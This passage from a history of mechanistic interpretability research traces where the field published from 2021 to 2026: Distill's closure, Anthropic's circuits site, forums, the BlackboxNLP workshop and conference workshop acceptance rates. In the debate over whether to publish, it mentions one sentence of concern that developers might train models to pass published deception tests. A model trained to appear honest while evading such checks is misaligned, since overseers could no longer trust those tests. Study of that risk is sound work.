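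Authors also used workshops to present work before a main conference, not only after a rejection. Wang and colleagues presented their circuit at the NeurIPS safety workshop five months before ICLR. *Neural Networks Learn Representation Theory*, an earlier version of the group operations paper, appeared at ICLR's workshop on physics for machine learning, and the full paper appeared in the ICML proceedings that summer. The full paper was about whether different networks learn the same algorithm for combining the elements of a mathematical group, such as rotations or rearrangements. Physicists use the same mathematics, so the workshop was a reasonable choice, but few attendees would have come to hear about circuits.

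One difficulty for anyone who wanted to propose a circuits workshop in 2021 or 2022 was that they could not yet cite a main-track conference paper from the circuits community. They could have cited only Distill articles, long reports on Anthropic's website and a small number of academic papers whose authors might not have used the word "mechanistic". By the summer of 2023 they could have cited three main-track papers from the community, from two conferences.

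## Blogs, forums and invitation-only meetings

Before the summer of 2023, the researchers who came out of the Circuits thread published mostly on the web, in an online journal until it closed and then on Anthropic's own site and two discussion forums. They also talked in chat groups and at a few small meetings. Only the journal had formal review, but people checked some of the other work, occasionally more thoroughly than a conference referee would have.

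### Why Distill closed

Distill's founders hoped researchers would make more interactive articles if the articles counted as scientific publications. According to Distill's guide for authors, an editor took about one to four weeks to decide whether a submission was suitable, and peer review took another one to three months. Reviewers considered whether the article advanced discussion in the field, how well it communicated, and whether its claims matched its results. They posted their comments on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the journal made them public when it published the article. Readers could raise further problems at any time, and moderators could display a serious one in the article's margin if the author did not deal with it.

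On 2 July 2021, three weeks before ICML's workshop on explainable AI, the editors of *Distill* suspended the journal for a year. The suspension later became indefinite. *Distill* had been the circuits researchers' first venue, and nobody had excluded them from it. Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata, both lead authors on the Circuits thread, helped to close the journal and to draft the announcement, *Distill Hiatus* (2021).

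The main reason was that the volunteer editors were exhausted. They had spent more than 50 hours improving some of the early articles. They were also mentoring authors whose work they might then have to reject, which they found hard for themselves and for the authors. Few people made this kind of article, so a good share of Distill's articles also came from its own editors. Critics saw this as self-promotion, and the editors had held back several of their own articles to avoid that impression. They had already described such conflicts of interest as typical of a young field and expected them to ease as the team grew (Distill, 2018).

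The editors had also stopped believing in the journal's purpose. They thought that open-minded institutions would take a good interactive article seriously wherever it appeared, and that a journal's name would not persuade conservative ones. Authors were held back by the amount of work and the unusual mix of scientific and design skills required, which a journal could not supply.

The editors recommended that most authors publish on their own websites and ask colleagues for comments first. In formal review, they argued, authors have the most at stake and the least control, while overworked referees have no reason to hurry. Colleagues want to help and usually know the subject. The editors conceded that formal review can give feedback to junior researchers who have no other source of it, and can make rival groups answer each other's criticisms. This is a large concession, because informal review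 works best for people who already know experts.

### Anthropic's own site

Anthropic's researchers took this advice in December 2021, when they launched the Transformer Circuits Thread. They wrote on the site's home page that they would previously have submitted to the journal Distill, and were now following the example of "simply creating websites" for research projects. They thought interpretability benefited greatly from interactive articles, which a conference's PDF cannot contain.

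The site listed 16 items by the end of 2023. Besides the long reports, these included exercises, software descriptions and informal essays, which had no obvious place in conference proceedings. The researchers warned readers when a piece was rough. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), they asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and said they would probably never write papers about some of them. They also warned that "errors are very possible" in a set of videos, Transformer Circuits Thread's *Transformer Circuit Videos*.

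Anthropic kept publishing on its site after workshops on mechanistic interpretability had begun, although a workshop might have suited this unfinished material. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated feed of the site, includes a new report dated 6 July 2026. The lack of a workshop therefore cannot have been the main reason for publishing there.

### Forums, chat groups and meetings

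LessWrong is a forum about reasoning and AI, closely related to the Alignment Forum. Readers of both vote and comment on posts, and the response varies widely. A LessWrong topic page, *Transformer Circuits*, lists a January 2023 post on whether attention could do what a transformer's other layers do, which received seven comments. A November 2023 post about a single attention head received more votes but no comments.

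Some posts received careful feedback before publication. Black, Sharkey and colleagues at the AI safety company Conjecture thanked 17 people outside the company for comments on one long post. The commenters included Olah and Nelson Elhage of Anthropic, Neel Nanda, and Tom McGrath of DeepMind. An independent newcomer would have struggled to get comments from such a group.

The chat groups are harder to study because outsiders generally cannot search them. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention a reading group on Discord and a Slack workspace for open-source mechanistic work. These were useful for quick questions but left little for later researchers to find or cite.

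The largest known interpretability meeting of the period took place at MIT on 6 and 7 May 2023. On MIT's registration form, *Artificial Neuroscience Conference Registration*, the organisers offered to print accepted posters for free and asked about travel costs and hotel rooms. They were also planning a dinner cruise in Boston Harbor. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite this meeting as an example of an invitation-only workshop. The form does not mention invitations, though the organisers may have sent it only to people they had chosen.

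The programme went beyond reverse-engineering networks. *Provably Safe AGI* (Omohundro, 2023) describes a talk about using mathematical proof to keep very capable AI systems safe. The speakers also included established NLP interpretability researchers, so the meeting brought together people who rarely met in the forums. A regional successor, NEMI (2024), had public pages for registration and abstract submission.

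Circuits researchers also spoke at private or semi-private meetings on AI safety in general. *San Francisco Alignment Workshop* (2023) lists a talk by Olah on mechanistic interpretability that February, on the same day as talks by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike of OpenAI. It is unclear how people gained admission. Such a meeting could introduce circuits research to influential people in AI, but it was unlikely to include doctoral students working on saliency maps.

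### How much of the work stayed there

Saphra and Wiegreffe write that, until mid-2023, most mechanistic interpretability research circulated on blogs and forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. They add that researchers rarely posted findings on preprint servers or published them in academic venues.

They support this with a few examples, including the two chat groups and the MIT meeting, and with their knowledge of the people involved. They do not count posts or papers. Both have published in NLP interpretability, so they saw the forums as members of the community that felt left out, but they discussed their paper with Olah and Nanda as well as with NLP researchers.

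Their claim is plausible for the many short posts but less so for the best-known results, several of which had preprints by the end of April 2023. A researcher who read only preprints would have missed most of the discussion but could have found much of the important work.

### Checking a report without referees

The best-documented case of informal review is *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Elhage and colleagues published on Anthropic's site in September 2022. They wanted to know when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so they trained tiny networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen. Each network had to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and rebuild the list.

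In the smallest case, two features pass through a single number. Leaving out a constant that the full model adds, the network rebuilds feature $i$ as

$$\hat{x}_i = \text{ReLU}\big(w_i(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)\big),$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the strengths of the two features, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights learned in training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

One solution, a simple example of superposition, gives the features opposite weights, 1 and −1. If only the first feature is present, with strength 0.8, the network rebuilds the pair perfectly as 0.8 and 0. But if the strengths are 0.8 and 0.6, they largely cancel and the network returns 0.2 and 0. Opposite weights therefore work well when features are rare and seldom occur together, because such errors are then only occasional.

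Elhage and colleagues invited comments on the report from several outside researchers who had already discussed early results with them. They printed the comments below the report, following Distill's earlier experiments with discussion articles. The page now has ten comments, some added months later. Six describe successful replications by researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, among others. The early replicators wrote their own code from a draft of the report, so a bug in Anthropic's code would probably not have affected their results.

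McGrath repeated the experiments and also solved the case of two features exactly. He found another solution, in which both weights are about $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the network returns the average of the two strengths for each feature. With strengths of 0.8 and 0.6, it returns 0.7 twice, which is much closer than the 0.2 and 0 that opposite weights give. With strengths of 0.8 and 0, it returns 0.4 twice, whereas opposite weights give the perfect answer. Averaging is better when both features matter and are usually present. Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realised this solution could arise unless the features were correlated.

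Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research found that the boundary between storing features separately and storing them in superposition moved when the network used an activation function other than ReLU. This limits how far the original diagrams generalise. Redwood later published a separate paper on the subject.

Nanda carried out the most demanding check. Elhage and colleagues had assumed that networks represent features as directions in their activations. Other researchers had found evidence against this in a network trained to play the board game Othello. They could recover the state of the board from the network's activations, but not with a linear probe, which should have worked if each feature was a direction. Olah predicted that the network was using directions for a different set of features. Nanda reached the same idea independently and confirmed it. The network recorded whether each piece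 belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. Because the players alternate, black pieces switched between these two categories on every move, so a linear probe could not consistently identify them.

Olah had made the prediction before the result was known, so the assumption could have failed this test. But the evidence came from a network trained on one board game. Most of the other checks used the same kind of toy network as the original report, and Elhage and colleagues were unsure how many of their findings would hold for real models.

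### What referees add

Conference review differs from these channels in who chooses the reviewers and what power they have.

| | Comments on *Toy Models* | Forum post | Distill | ICLR main track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewers | Mostly the report's authors | Nobody, since readers volunteered | An editor | The conference |
| Power to reject | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Record | Signed comments, some with replies | Public comments | Public reviews of published articles | Public, anonymous reviews |
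| Speed | Some replications finished before publication | Comments within hours, or never | Roughly one to four months | About half a year from submission to conference |

Commenters on *Toy Models* reran its experiments, which referees seldom have time to do. But their independence was limited. The paper's authors had chosen the first commenters, two of the ten comments were co-written by one of the paper's authors, and no comment disputed the main conclusion. None reported repeating the experiments on adversarial examples. The people involved also reviewed one another's work. McGrath, Olah and Elhage commented on drafts of the Conjecture post, and Conjecture researchers contributed a comment to *Toy Models*.

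*Toy Models of Superposition* (2024), a code companion, is an outsider's attempt to reproduce every plot in the original report. Its writer found the report in the fall of 2023 and started work the following spring. The plots could be reproduced because the networks were tiny and the report described them fully. Outsiders could not have repeated all the work on induction heads in the same way, because Anthropic had not released its large models.

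Referees are better placed to insist that an author's claims match the evidence than website commenters, who can only hope that the author agrees. The ICLR referee who noticed that Wang and colleagues had misdescribed their task did not need to rerun anything, and the group had a strong reason to fix the problem.

Forum authors sometimes agreed with criticism in the comments. After Lee Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture posted early results on sparse autoencoders, Sharkey wrote that comments by Tom Lieberum and Ryan Greenblatt had reduced his confidence in how the team generated its artificial data. Other researchers then repeated the artificial-data part of the work in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. They shared their code because Conjecture's was proprietary, and they named two further replications. The original method had worked on artificial data but struggled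 on real models, so these replications confirmed the easier part of the result. Sharkey later co-wrote the sparse autoencoder paper that appeared at ATTRIB.

Peer-reviewed papers can still contradict each other. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues describe two that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, one of them the group operations paper from ICML 2023. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods too different to compare. Lan and colleagues want researchers to keep reviewing work after publication under shared guidelines, similar to what Distill attempted with its margin notes.

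### The reasons for staying outside conferences

Researchers gave several reasons for publishing on the web. Distill's editors stressed speed and the freedom to publish work that fitted no existing journal's scope. Anthropic's researchers wanted interactive diagrams. Informal formats also took less effort. Nanda, who co-wrote the 2021 framework for transformer circuits, recorded a three-hour commentary on it, including which parts did or did not replicate. He explained in the accompanying note, *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, that recording it was much easier than writing a paper.

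Another reason was the audience. Many circuits researchers hoped their work would make advanced AI safer, and the people most likely to use it for that purpose were already on the forums. A conference would have brought more readers, but most of them had other interests.

These reasons explain the lack of main-track papers better than the lack of workshop submissions. Workshops were faster and often non-archival, so a researcher could have put an interactive report online and presented a short version at a workshop. But a researcher who feared the consequences of publishing had a reason to avoid both workshops and the main track.

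### Whether to publish at all

The fear was that research on how models work would help companies build more powerful ones before anyone knew how to make them safe. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) examined it at length in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* Both had contributed to this research. Marius Hobbhahn had replicated parts of *Toy Models*, and Lawrence Chan had co-authored the grokking paper.

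Hobbhahn and Chan began with the case for publishing. Making AI safe would probably require many people to build on one another's work, they argued, and secrecy would exclude newcomers without connections. Publication would also help researchers get jobs and grants and encourage them to make their findings robust. If the work regularly appeared at machine learning conferences, people outside the safety community might discover the field and join it. Hobbhahn and Chan thought mechanistic interpretability especially suited academic venues because it was less speculative than much other safety research.

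Against this, they described three ways in which a finding could make models more capable:

- **Direct use.** An attempt to make a network easier to understand could also make it perform better. They knew of no case where this had happened.
- **Inspiration.** Two recent papers on improving models had cited the induction-heads work as a core motivation, and the authors of those papers confirmed this.
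- **Faster development.** Engineers who could see whether a model had learned something would be able to improve it more quickly.

Some researchers also worried that developers might train models to pass published tests for deception, which would make the tests less useful. A researcher who regretted publishing could not take the information back.

Hobbhahn and Chan expected the benefits and dangers of interpretability to grow together, since tools that revealed more about a model would be more useful for both helpful and harmful purposes. Publications might have been harmless so far only because interpretability did not yet work very well. They also expected a few findings to have most of the impact, so five harmless publications would be weak evidence that a major one was safe.

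They recommended deciding case by case how widely to share work. Researchers could share a document privately, post it on a forum, release a preprint or submit to a conference, each step reaching a wider audience. A paper describing another circuit carried very little risk, while a fundamental insight into how networks store information needed more caution. By this standard, most circuits papers from 2022 and 2023 could have gone to a workshop. The steps were also less distinct than they looked, because a popular forum post, such as Nanda's on grokking, could reach a large audience.

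The researchers they consulted disagreed. Nanda wanted a large field that included academics, and thought beginners worried far too much about causing harm. Stephen Casper pointed out that methods for making networks more interpretable often made them perform worse. He added that if a project really was too dangerous to publish, it was often better not to do it. Nate Soares would have preferred a large community that shared its findings only internally.

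Several readers who replied to Hobbhahn and Chan urged more contact with universities. An academic with students at the University of Melbourne argued that safety research could not grow enough without existing academics, and that since they would publish something in any case, it was better that they publish on interpretability than on making models more powerful. Another reader quoted the argument that interpretability tools would improve as cars had, through many small changes by many people, so secrecy would do more harm than it seemed. A third reported that experienced academics found the field's aims too ambitious, but this reader thought more publications might change their minds.

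James Payor admired the Transformer Circuits work but thought publishing it had probably been harmful, because improving models was easier than understanding them and attracted far more people. He preferred invitation-only research workshops because he thought they were safer than public ones, but most supporters of a conference workshop would have wanted strangers to come.

There was little evidence that publishing interpretability research had caused harm. In a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post from September 2023, Chan recalled that concern over a language model design called H3 had helped to prompt the original discussion. He doubted that H3 should change many minds, since he knew of no advance credited to interpretability that had lasted as models grew. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, however, Potts credits studies of attention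 mechanisms with many fundamental improvements to models and presents this as an argument for interpretability, though Payor would presumably have seen it as a reason for secrecy. Much of that work was informal analysis rather than circuit research, so it does not show that publishing circuit research was dangerous.

Fear probably kept some results private, but it cannot explain why other work appeared on blogs and forums rather than at workshops. Anyone at a company developing AI could read Anthropic's site or LessWrong, so a researcher worried enough to avoid a workshop would have had good reason to avoid those too.

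### Work that outsiders could not find

Critics were more concerned about isolation. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science database for works on mechanistic interpretability and machine learning, they found only scattered examples from 2010 to 2022 and 23 publications from 2024. A search for interpretable machine learning returned 960 from 2024. This gap makes the field look more isolated than it was, because many relevant papers do not use the word "mechanistic", but someone who relied on such a database in 2022 could have concluded that the field barely existed.

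Isolation also led to repeated work. NLP researchers complained that the newcomers were rediscovering their methods, and the same thing could happen within the forums. Sharkey learned from the comments on the sparse autoencoder post that another team had been working on similar ideas. The forum revealed the overlap soon after the work appeared, probably sooner than a conference would have. It was less useful for finding older research in other fields. After *Toy Models* came out, readers told Elhage and colleagues about further related work. They added a list of it to the report but admitted they did not understand it well enough to review it in detail.

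Defenders of the newer work argued that its detailed accounts of mechanisms gave a deeper understanding of models, even where the methods were familiar. This was a better answer to the charge of unoriginality than to the charge of isolation, on which some members of the community agreed with the critics. Hobbhahn and Chan warned that academics usually did not count a blog post as research, however good it was. One participant in the debate thought interpretability researchers wrote too few conference papers and perhaps too many blog posts.

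Each community could easily misread the other's silence. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that circuits researchers may have taken NLP researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest, when many NLP researchers did not know about the discussions.

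## The NLP workshop that already existed: BlackboxNLP

Many NLP interpretability researchers met every year at BlackboxNLP, a peer-reviewed workshop on analysing and interpreting neural networks that process language. It runs alongside conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for NLP, so it does not appear in the programmes of NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the first edition, in 2018, immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference. In July 2020, ACL's annual conference also gave "Interpretability and Analysis" its own main-conference track. In 2023, ICLR still had no such category and listed the grokking paper under "Social Aspects of Machine Learning".

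### Three years of figures

From 2021 to 2023, BlackboxNLP took place at Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), a large yearly NLP conference. These details come from the organisers' introductions to BlackboxNLP (2021), *Proceedings of the Workshop* (2022) and *Proceedings of the Sixth Workshop* (2023).

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | Not given | 76 | 66 |
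| Archival papers accepted | 43 | 37 | 29 |
| Extended abstracts accepted | 8 | 13 | 17 |
| Share of submissions accepted | Unknown | 66% | 70% |
| Guest papers from *Findings* | 11 | 28 | 19 |

*Findings* is a companion publication for papers that passed a conference's review but did not make its main proceedings. BlackboxNLP hosted posters of such papers. Not counting these posters, the workshop accepted 50 papers and abstracts in 2022, when the average NeurIPS workshop had just under 30.

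The series also continued through a change of organisers. Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion, one of its founders, helped to run all three editions from 2021 to 2023, but the other five organisers in 2023 had not organised either of the previous two. There were therefore enough papers, reviewers and volunteers for a yearly interpretability workshop in this period, at least for language models. BlackboxNLP may have made a general workshop at NeurIPS or ICML less likely, because the people with the most experience of running one already had a place to meet, though no organiser is on record as giving that reason.

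### Old methods and their mechanistic counterparts

Circuits research began with image models, where it was a real departure from saliency maps. It turned to language in 2021, and Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that there its goals and methods directly continued what NLP researchers were already doing. Their history suggests several pairs:

| Earlier work on language | Mechanistic counterpart |
|---|---|
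| Probes that read grammatical properties from a network's hidden states, from 2016 | Linear directions that represent a property |
| Causal interventions on a network's activations, from 2018 | Activation patching |
| Arithmetic on word vectors, from 2013 | Steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's output |
| Studies linking single neurons to sentiment or syntax, from 2017 | Circuits made of several components |
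| Sparse word representations, from 2018 | Sparse autoencoders |

The second pair caused a dispute over credit. In his 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda traced activation patching to the ROME paper, published that year by Meng and colleagues. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two groups, led by Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger, had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.

At BlackboxNLP in 2021, Adly Templeton presented a way to rewrite word representations as sparse combinations of simpler parts. Two years later, Templeton co-authored Anthropic's sparse autoencoder study, which applied a similar idea to the activations inside a language model.

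### Probes and linear directions in detail

Suppose researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, to find out whether a language model keeps track of grammatical number. They run the model on many sentences, record the activations $h$ at some layer, and label each sentence by whether its subject is singular or plural. A linear probe then learns a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and computes

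$$s = w^{\top}h + b.$$

The probe predicts "plural" if $s$ is positive and "singular" if $s$ is negative. The weights $w$ define a direction in activation space, so a trained linear probe and a mechanistic researcher's "linear direction" can be the same mathematical object.

NLP researchers learned early that an accurate probe can mislead. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite experiments in which badly designed probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. A flexible enough probe can learn the task by itself, and its accuracy then reveals little about the network. Researchers responded with better baselines, simpler probes and measures that penalised a probe's complexity.

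These precautions still do not show that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and watch the output. One possible edit is

$$h' = h - \frac{2s}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w,$$

which turns the probe's score from $s$ into $-s$ and leaves everything perpendicular to $w$ alone. If the model was about to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and now prefers "is", the direction affects its choice of verb. NLP researchers were using interventions to validate probes by 2018. Sparse autoencoders, which Saphra and Wiegreffe treat as a kind of unsupervised probe, raised the same worry again, and critics again asked for causal tests.

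The best-known mechanistic paper at BlackboxNLP was also a probing study. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, was one of eight talks in 2023. It built on Nanda's finding that the Othello network represents whose piece is on a square, not the piece's colour.

A little algebra shows why that choice of labels matters. For an occupied square, let $m$ be 1 if the piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The piece's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

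$$c = m\,t.$$

If the network stores $m$ and $t$ along separate directions, a linear probe can read either one but not $c$, because a weighted sum cannot reproduce a product. On a graph of $m$ against $t$, the black cases are at two opposite corners of a square and the white cases are at the other two, so no straight line separates them. A nonlinear probe can separate them, which fits the earlier finding that only nonlinear probes recovered the board. The guess about which property the network tracked was new, but the methods in this explanation would have been familiar to anyone at BlackboxNLP.

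### How much mechanistic work appeared there

The Othello paper was one of several related contributions to BlackboxNLP. In 2022, when NeurIPS had no dedicated interpretability workshop, BlackboxNLP's organisers invited Catherine Olsson of Anthropic to give a keynote on induction heads, and David Bau gave another on editing facts in language models, including the ROME method. Among the archival papers, Ban and colleagues used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect passes through a particular internal component, and De Cao and colleagues searched for small sets of neurons to intervene on.

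In 2023 the organisers added mechanistic interpretability to the workshop's list of topics. Judging by titles, five of that year's 29 archival papers would pass the test for circuits-style work applied earlier to ATTRIB, which asks whether a paper studies what particular parts of a trained network contribute:

- Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg's study of the Othello network.
- Chintam and colleagues' search for the components responsible for gender bias.
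- Sakarvadia and colleagues' method of injecting "memories" into a model as it runs, to correct failures of reasoning.
- Huang, Geiger and colleagues' test of written explanations of neurons.
- Baeumel and colleagues' study of how neurons in BERT encode words.

Three of the extended abstracts also count as mechanistic research: two software tools, for analysing attention heads and subnetworks, and a study of "backtracking circuits" in models trained to search trees. That brings the total to eight out of 46, about a sixth. ATTRIB, held in New Orleans eight days later, had at least seven out of at least 31. BlackboxNLP in Singapore therefore had about as much mechanistic research that December as ATTRIB did.

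However, the authors were mostly different people. AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, introduced Nanda as a former colleague of Chris Olah at Anthropic, but several of the other authors were regulars at BlackboxNLP. Michael Hanna, a co-author of the gender bias paper, had presented there in 2021, and Geiger had a paper on the 2022 programme. Much of the growth in mechanistic work at BlackboxNLP therefore seems to have come from NLP researchers taking up the subject, rather more than from circuits researchers joining the workshop.

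The situation had not changed much by the 2024 workshop, where Saphra and Wiegreffe presented their history of the word "mechanistic". They wrote on one slide that members of the mechanistic community "rarely attend" ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, "despite outreach". This was an impression rather than a count of papers. Both had helped organise the workshop in 2022, which put them in a good position to judge but also gave them a stake in where people submitted.

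### Why the circuits researchers stayed away

Saphra and Wiegreffe think mechanistic researchers preferred machine learning venues and would rather create new workshops there than join an NLP one. This may be partly because language research had low standing in machine learning at the time. Saphra found that more than three times as many ICML 2020 papers cited the leading computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. Many people regarded images as the core of machine learning and language as an application. Researchers who had started with image models, such as the Circuits group, may not have seen an NLP workshop as the natural place for general claims about neural networks.

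Many of the newcomers also didn't know the NLP literature. Some came to the field from outside machine learning because they believed that advanced AI might threaten human survival and that understanding models would reduce the danger. Popular guides for beginners often covered language model research only from 2021 or 2022 onward, which left out most of what BlackboxNLP had published. A beginner who relied on such a guide would have had little reason to look for the workshop.

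The third reason was ACL's rule on preprints, which Saphra and Wiegreffe call a discouraging factor. To keep reviewers from learning who had written a paper, ACL barred authors from posting or updating a version under their own names from one month before the submission deadline until the decision. BlackboxNLP's 2023 deadline was 1 September and its decisions came on 6 October, so the ACL rule would have stopped authors from posting or updating a named version for more than nine weeks. They could have posted one in July, but they would then have had to declare the preprint and avoid publicising it further. The rule covered any unrefereed paper that authors put online themselves, so a long forum post might have counted too. This was a poor fit for researchers who published first and revised in response to comments.

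But the rule did not apply to BlackboxNLP. ACL recommended it to workshops that used double-blind review, yet BlackboxNLP (2022) and BlackboxNLP (2023) accepted papers regardless of when a preprint had appeared. The rule can help explain why circuits papers were missing from ACL's main track, but it explains their absence from the workshop only if authors wrongly assumed that it applied there. ACL removed the rule for deadlines from 12 January 2024 and told authors that they could publicly post and discuss their submissions. Saphra and Wiegreffe still found mechanistic researchers rare at the workshop that November. This continued rarity suggests that the rule was not the main obstacle, although ten months is a short time for habits to change.

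BlackboxNLP was in some ways easier to enter than the machine learning workshops. Its 2023 call for papers invited two-page abstracts of work that had appeared outside NLP, and these did not have to be anonymous. Wang and colleagues could therefore have presented their ICLR paper on indirect object identification at the workshop in Singapore. The NeurIPS chairs, by contrast, had told workshop organisers to exclude work already published at a machine learning conference. The BlackboxNLP abstracts were also non-archival, so researchers could present unfinished work and submit it to another venue later.

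### The invitation and the panel

Belinkov made the outreach public in a 2023 social media post, telling mechanistic researchers that the NLP community was interested in their work and asking them to submit it to BlackboxNLP and the interpretability tracks of the main NLP conferences. Belinkov added that they did not have to approve of other approaches, because "engagement through common conferences would help the community grow".

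The 2023 workshop ended with an hour-long panel on mechanistic interpretability. Antoine Bosselut had already addressed the subject that afternoon in an invited talk, "From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Reasoning". He complained that the best methods for interpreting what a model knows were of little practical help in changing it, and described a search for the subnetworks responsible for particular pieces of knowledge.

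The panel discussed the divide between the communities. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Nanda conceded that mechanistic researchers had begun to engage with general machine learning conferences but not with specialised NLP venues, even though those venues had similar aims and methods. The concession carries some weight because Nanda, who had given a talk at the workshop that morning, had more reason than most to claim otherwise.

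The invitation did not noticeably increase submissions. BlackboxNLP received ten fewer in 2023 than in 2022, although the post may have come too late to affect the September deadline.

### The dispute over rediscovery

The two communities also disagreed about how much of the mechanistic work was new. Several NLP researchers complained on social media that newcomers were presenting old ideas as discoveries. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yoav Artzi compared one result to an example from a 2014 paper on word vectors, though he conceded that modern models probably did it much better. Belinkov called a paper on reading and controlling a model's representations important, but objected that it ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines.

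The complaint about baselines is the most serious of these because it concerns whether results are right, not only who deserves credit. A researcher who has not read the debate over probes may repeat the mistake of trusting a probe because it is accurate. Formal review could have helped, since ACL expects authors to cite all relevant refereed work, though it may excuse them for missing unpublished work. A circuits researcher who submitted to an ACL conference would have had to read the NLP papers, while NLP authors could more easily be excused for missing a forum post. This made submitting harder for newcomers and perhaps gave them another reason to publish elsewhere.

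Defenders of the mechanistic work replied that their aims and standards were different. Bereska and Gavves, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), distinguish the field by its concern with AI safety and its ambition to reverse-engineer a network completely, perhaps into something as explicit as pseudocode. Most probing studies tested only whether a network represented a given property. In the 2022 guide, Nanda wrote that the field "feels distinct" because of its culture, research taste and standards of evidence, but offered no strict technical boundary.

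An appeal to culture is hard to test, and it led to some odd classifications. Nanda's guide counted activation patching as mechanistic but not ROME, even though it credited ROME with introducing activation patching. The appeal to ambition is stronger, though few papers of the period came close to fully explaining any model trained on ordinary text.

The defence is strongest for particular results. NLP researchers had already catalogued attention heads with predictable behaviour by 2019, but the induction-heads paper explained how two heads work together to produce an ability that neither has alone. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who otherwise sympathise with the charge of rediscovery, accept that this went beyond earlier research and excited NLP researchers. They also note that mechanistic studies of attention more often backed their claims with causal tests. The critics were mostly right that the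 methods had precedents, but a familiar method can still produce a new result, as with the Othello network.

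## Competition for workshop slots and the first dedicated workshop in 2024

Circuits researchers who did not want to join an NLP workshop could start their own at a machine learning conference only if its workshop chairs accepted their proposal. From 2021 to 2023, the NeurIPS chairs rejected 223 of 404 proposals. With more than half of proposals rejected, researchers might have wanted a dedicated interpretability workshop and still not had one.

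### How the chairs judged proposals

For 2023, Lin and colleagues allowed NeurIPS workshop proposals three pages on the workshop and two on its organisers, and told reviewers they need not read any further. They asked reviewers to consider whether the problem was important and topical, how much time the programme left for discussion, how good the invited speakers were, whether the team could run a complex event, and how diverse the organisers and speakers were. Proposers also had to explain how their workshop would differ from the hundreds that NeurIPS had already hosted.

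The chairs treated the reviews as advice and decided by consensus and judgment rather than by adding up scores, a rule that NeurIPS (2021) had published in the same words two years earlier. They also wanted a balance between research areas and between theory and applications, so a proposal's chances depended partly on what other people had submitted. Federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on many separate devices, was crowded in 2021, reinforcement learning in 2022, and large language models in 2023. The chairs' wish for balance could help a good proposal on a less popular subject.

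Lin and colleagues had seen many proposals that were too broad but only a few that were too narrow, so a workshop on reverse-engineering networks was probably a safer proposal at NeurIPS than one on interpretability in general. It may have been the riskier proposal at ICLR, whose chairs tried to avoid narrow topics in 2023. The general interpretability workshops of 2016 to 2020 gave a successor no advantage, because NeurIPS gave no credit for belonging to a series and expected each new edition to bring in new organisers.

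Other criteria were harder for a small community to meet. Organisers could not give talks at their own workshop, so each well-known researcher who helped to organise one left fewer potential speakers. Lin and colleagues were also wary of teams whose members had all recently graduated from the same institution, and they preferred teams with some experience of running events. Much of the best-known circuits work of 2021 and 2022 came from Anthropic, whose researchers would have needed partners and speakers from other organisations, where few people worked in the field.

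The chairs did not apply all of their advice strictly. Lin and colleagues wrote that it was unclear why a workshop would need more than five or six organisers, but they accepted ATTRIB and XAI in Action, which both had more.

ICML's criteria were similar, but ICML (2022) also asked how a workshop's theme connected to ICML papers and past workshops. A circuits proposal would have been weak on this criterion, because proposals were due on 23 February 2022, before the circuits community had its first main-track paper. But ICML also rewarded emerging topics and welcomed completely original workshops, so the proposal would have had a strong case on novelty, and the chairs could reasonably have accepted or rejected it.

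### Acceptance rates

The number of workshops depended heavily on the number of rooms. Walcott-Bryant, Tadesse and colleagues (2024), in *Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2024*, reported a record 103 workshop proposals for a venue with space for 20. Sui, Alquier and colleagues (2025), in *Workshops at ICLR 2025*, reported accepting twice as many the next year, mainly because the workshops ran over two days instead of one. The known ICML figures are also from later years. Neu and Paquette (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, reported 247 proposals, up from about 150 in 2025.

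The last column of the table follows the same rule as the earlier count of workshops, except that the programmes after 2023 were assessed by title alone.

| Programme | Proposals | Accepted | Rate | Workshops on interpretability or explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 | 131 | 60 | 46% | 1 |
| ICLR 2022 | 45 | 19 | 42% | 0 |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 106 | 63 | 59% | 0 |
| ICLR 2023 | 51 | 26 | 51% | 0 |
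| NeurIPS 2023 | 167 | 58 | 35% | 2 |
| ICLR 2024 | 103 | 20 | 19% | Not counted |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 204 | 56 | 27% | 2 |
| ICLR 2025 | 122 | 40 | 33% | 1 (applied) |
| ICML 2026 | 247 | 44 | 18% | 1 |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 454 | 102 | 22% | 5 |
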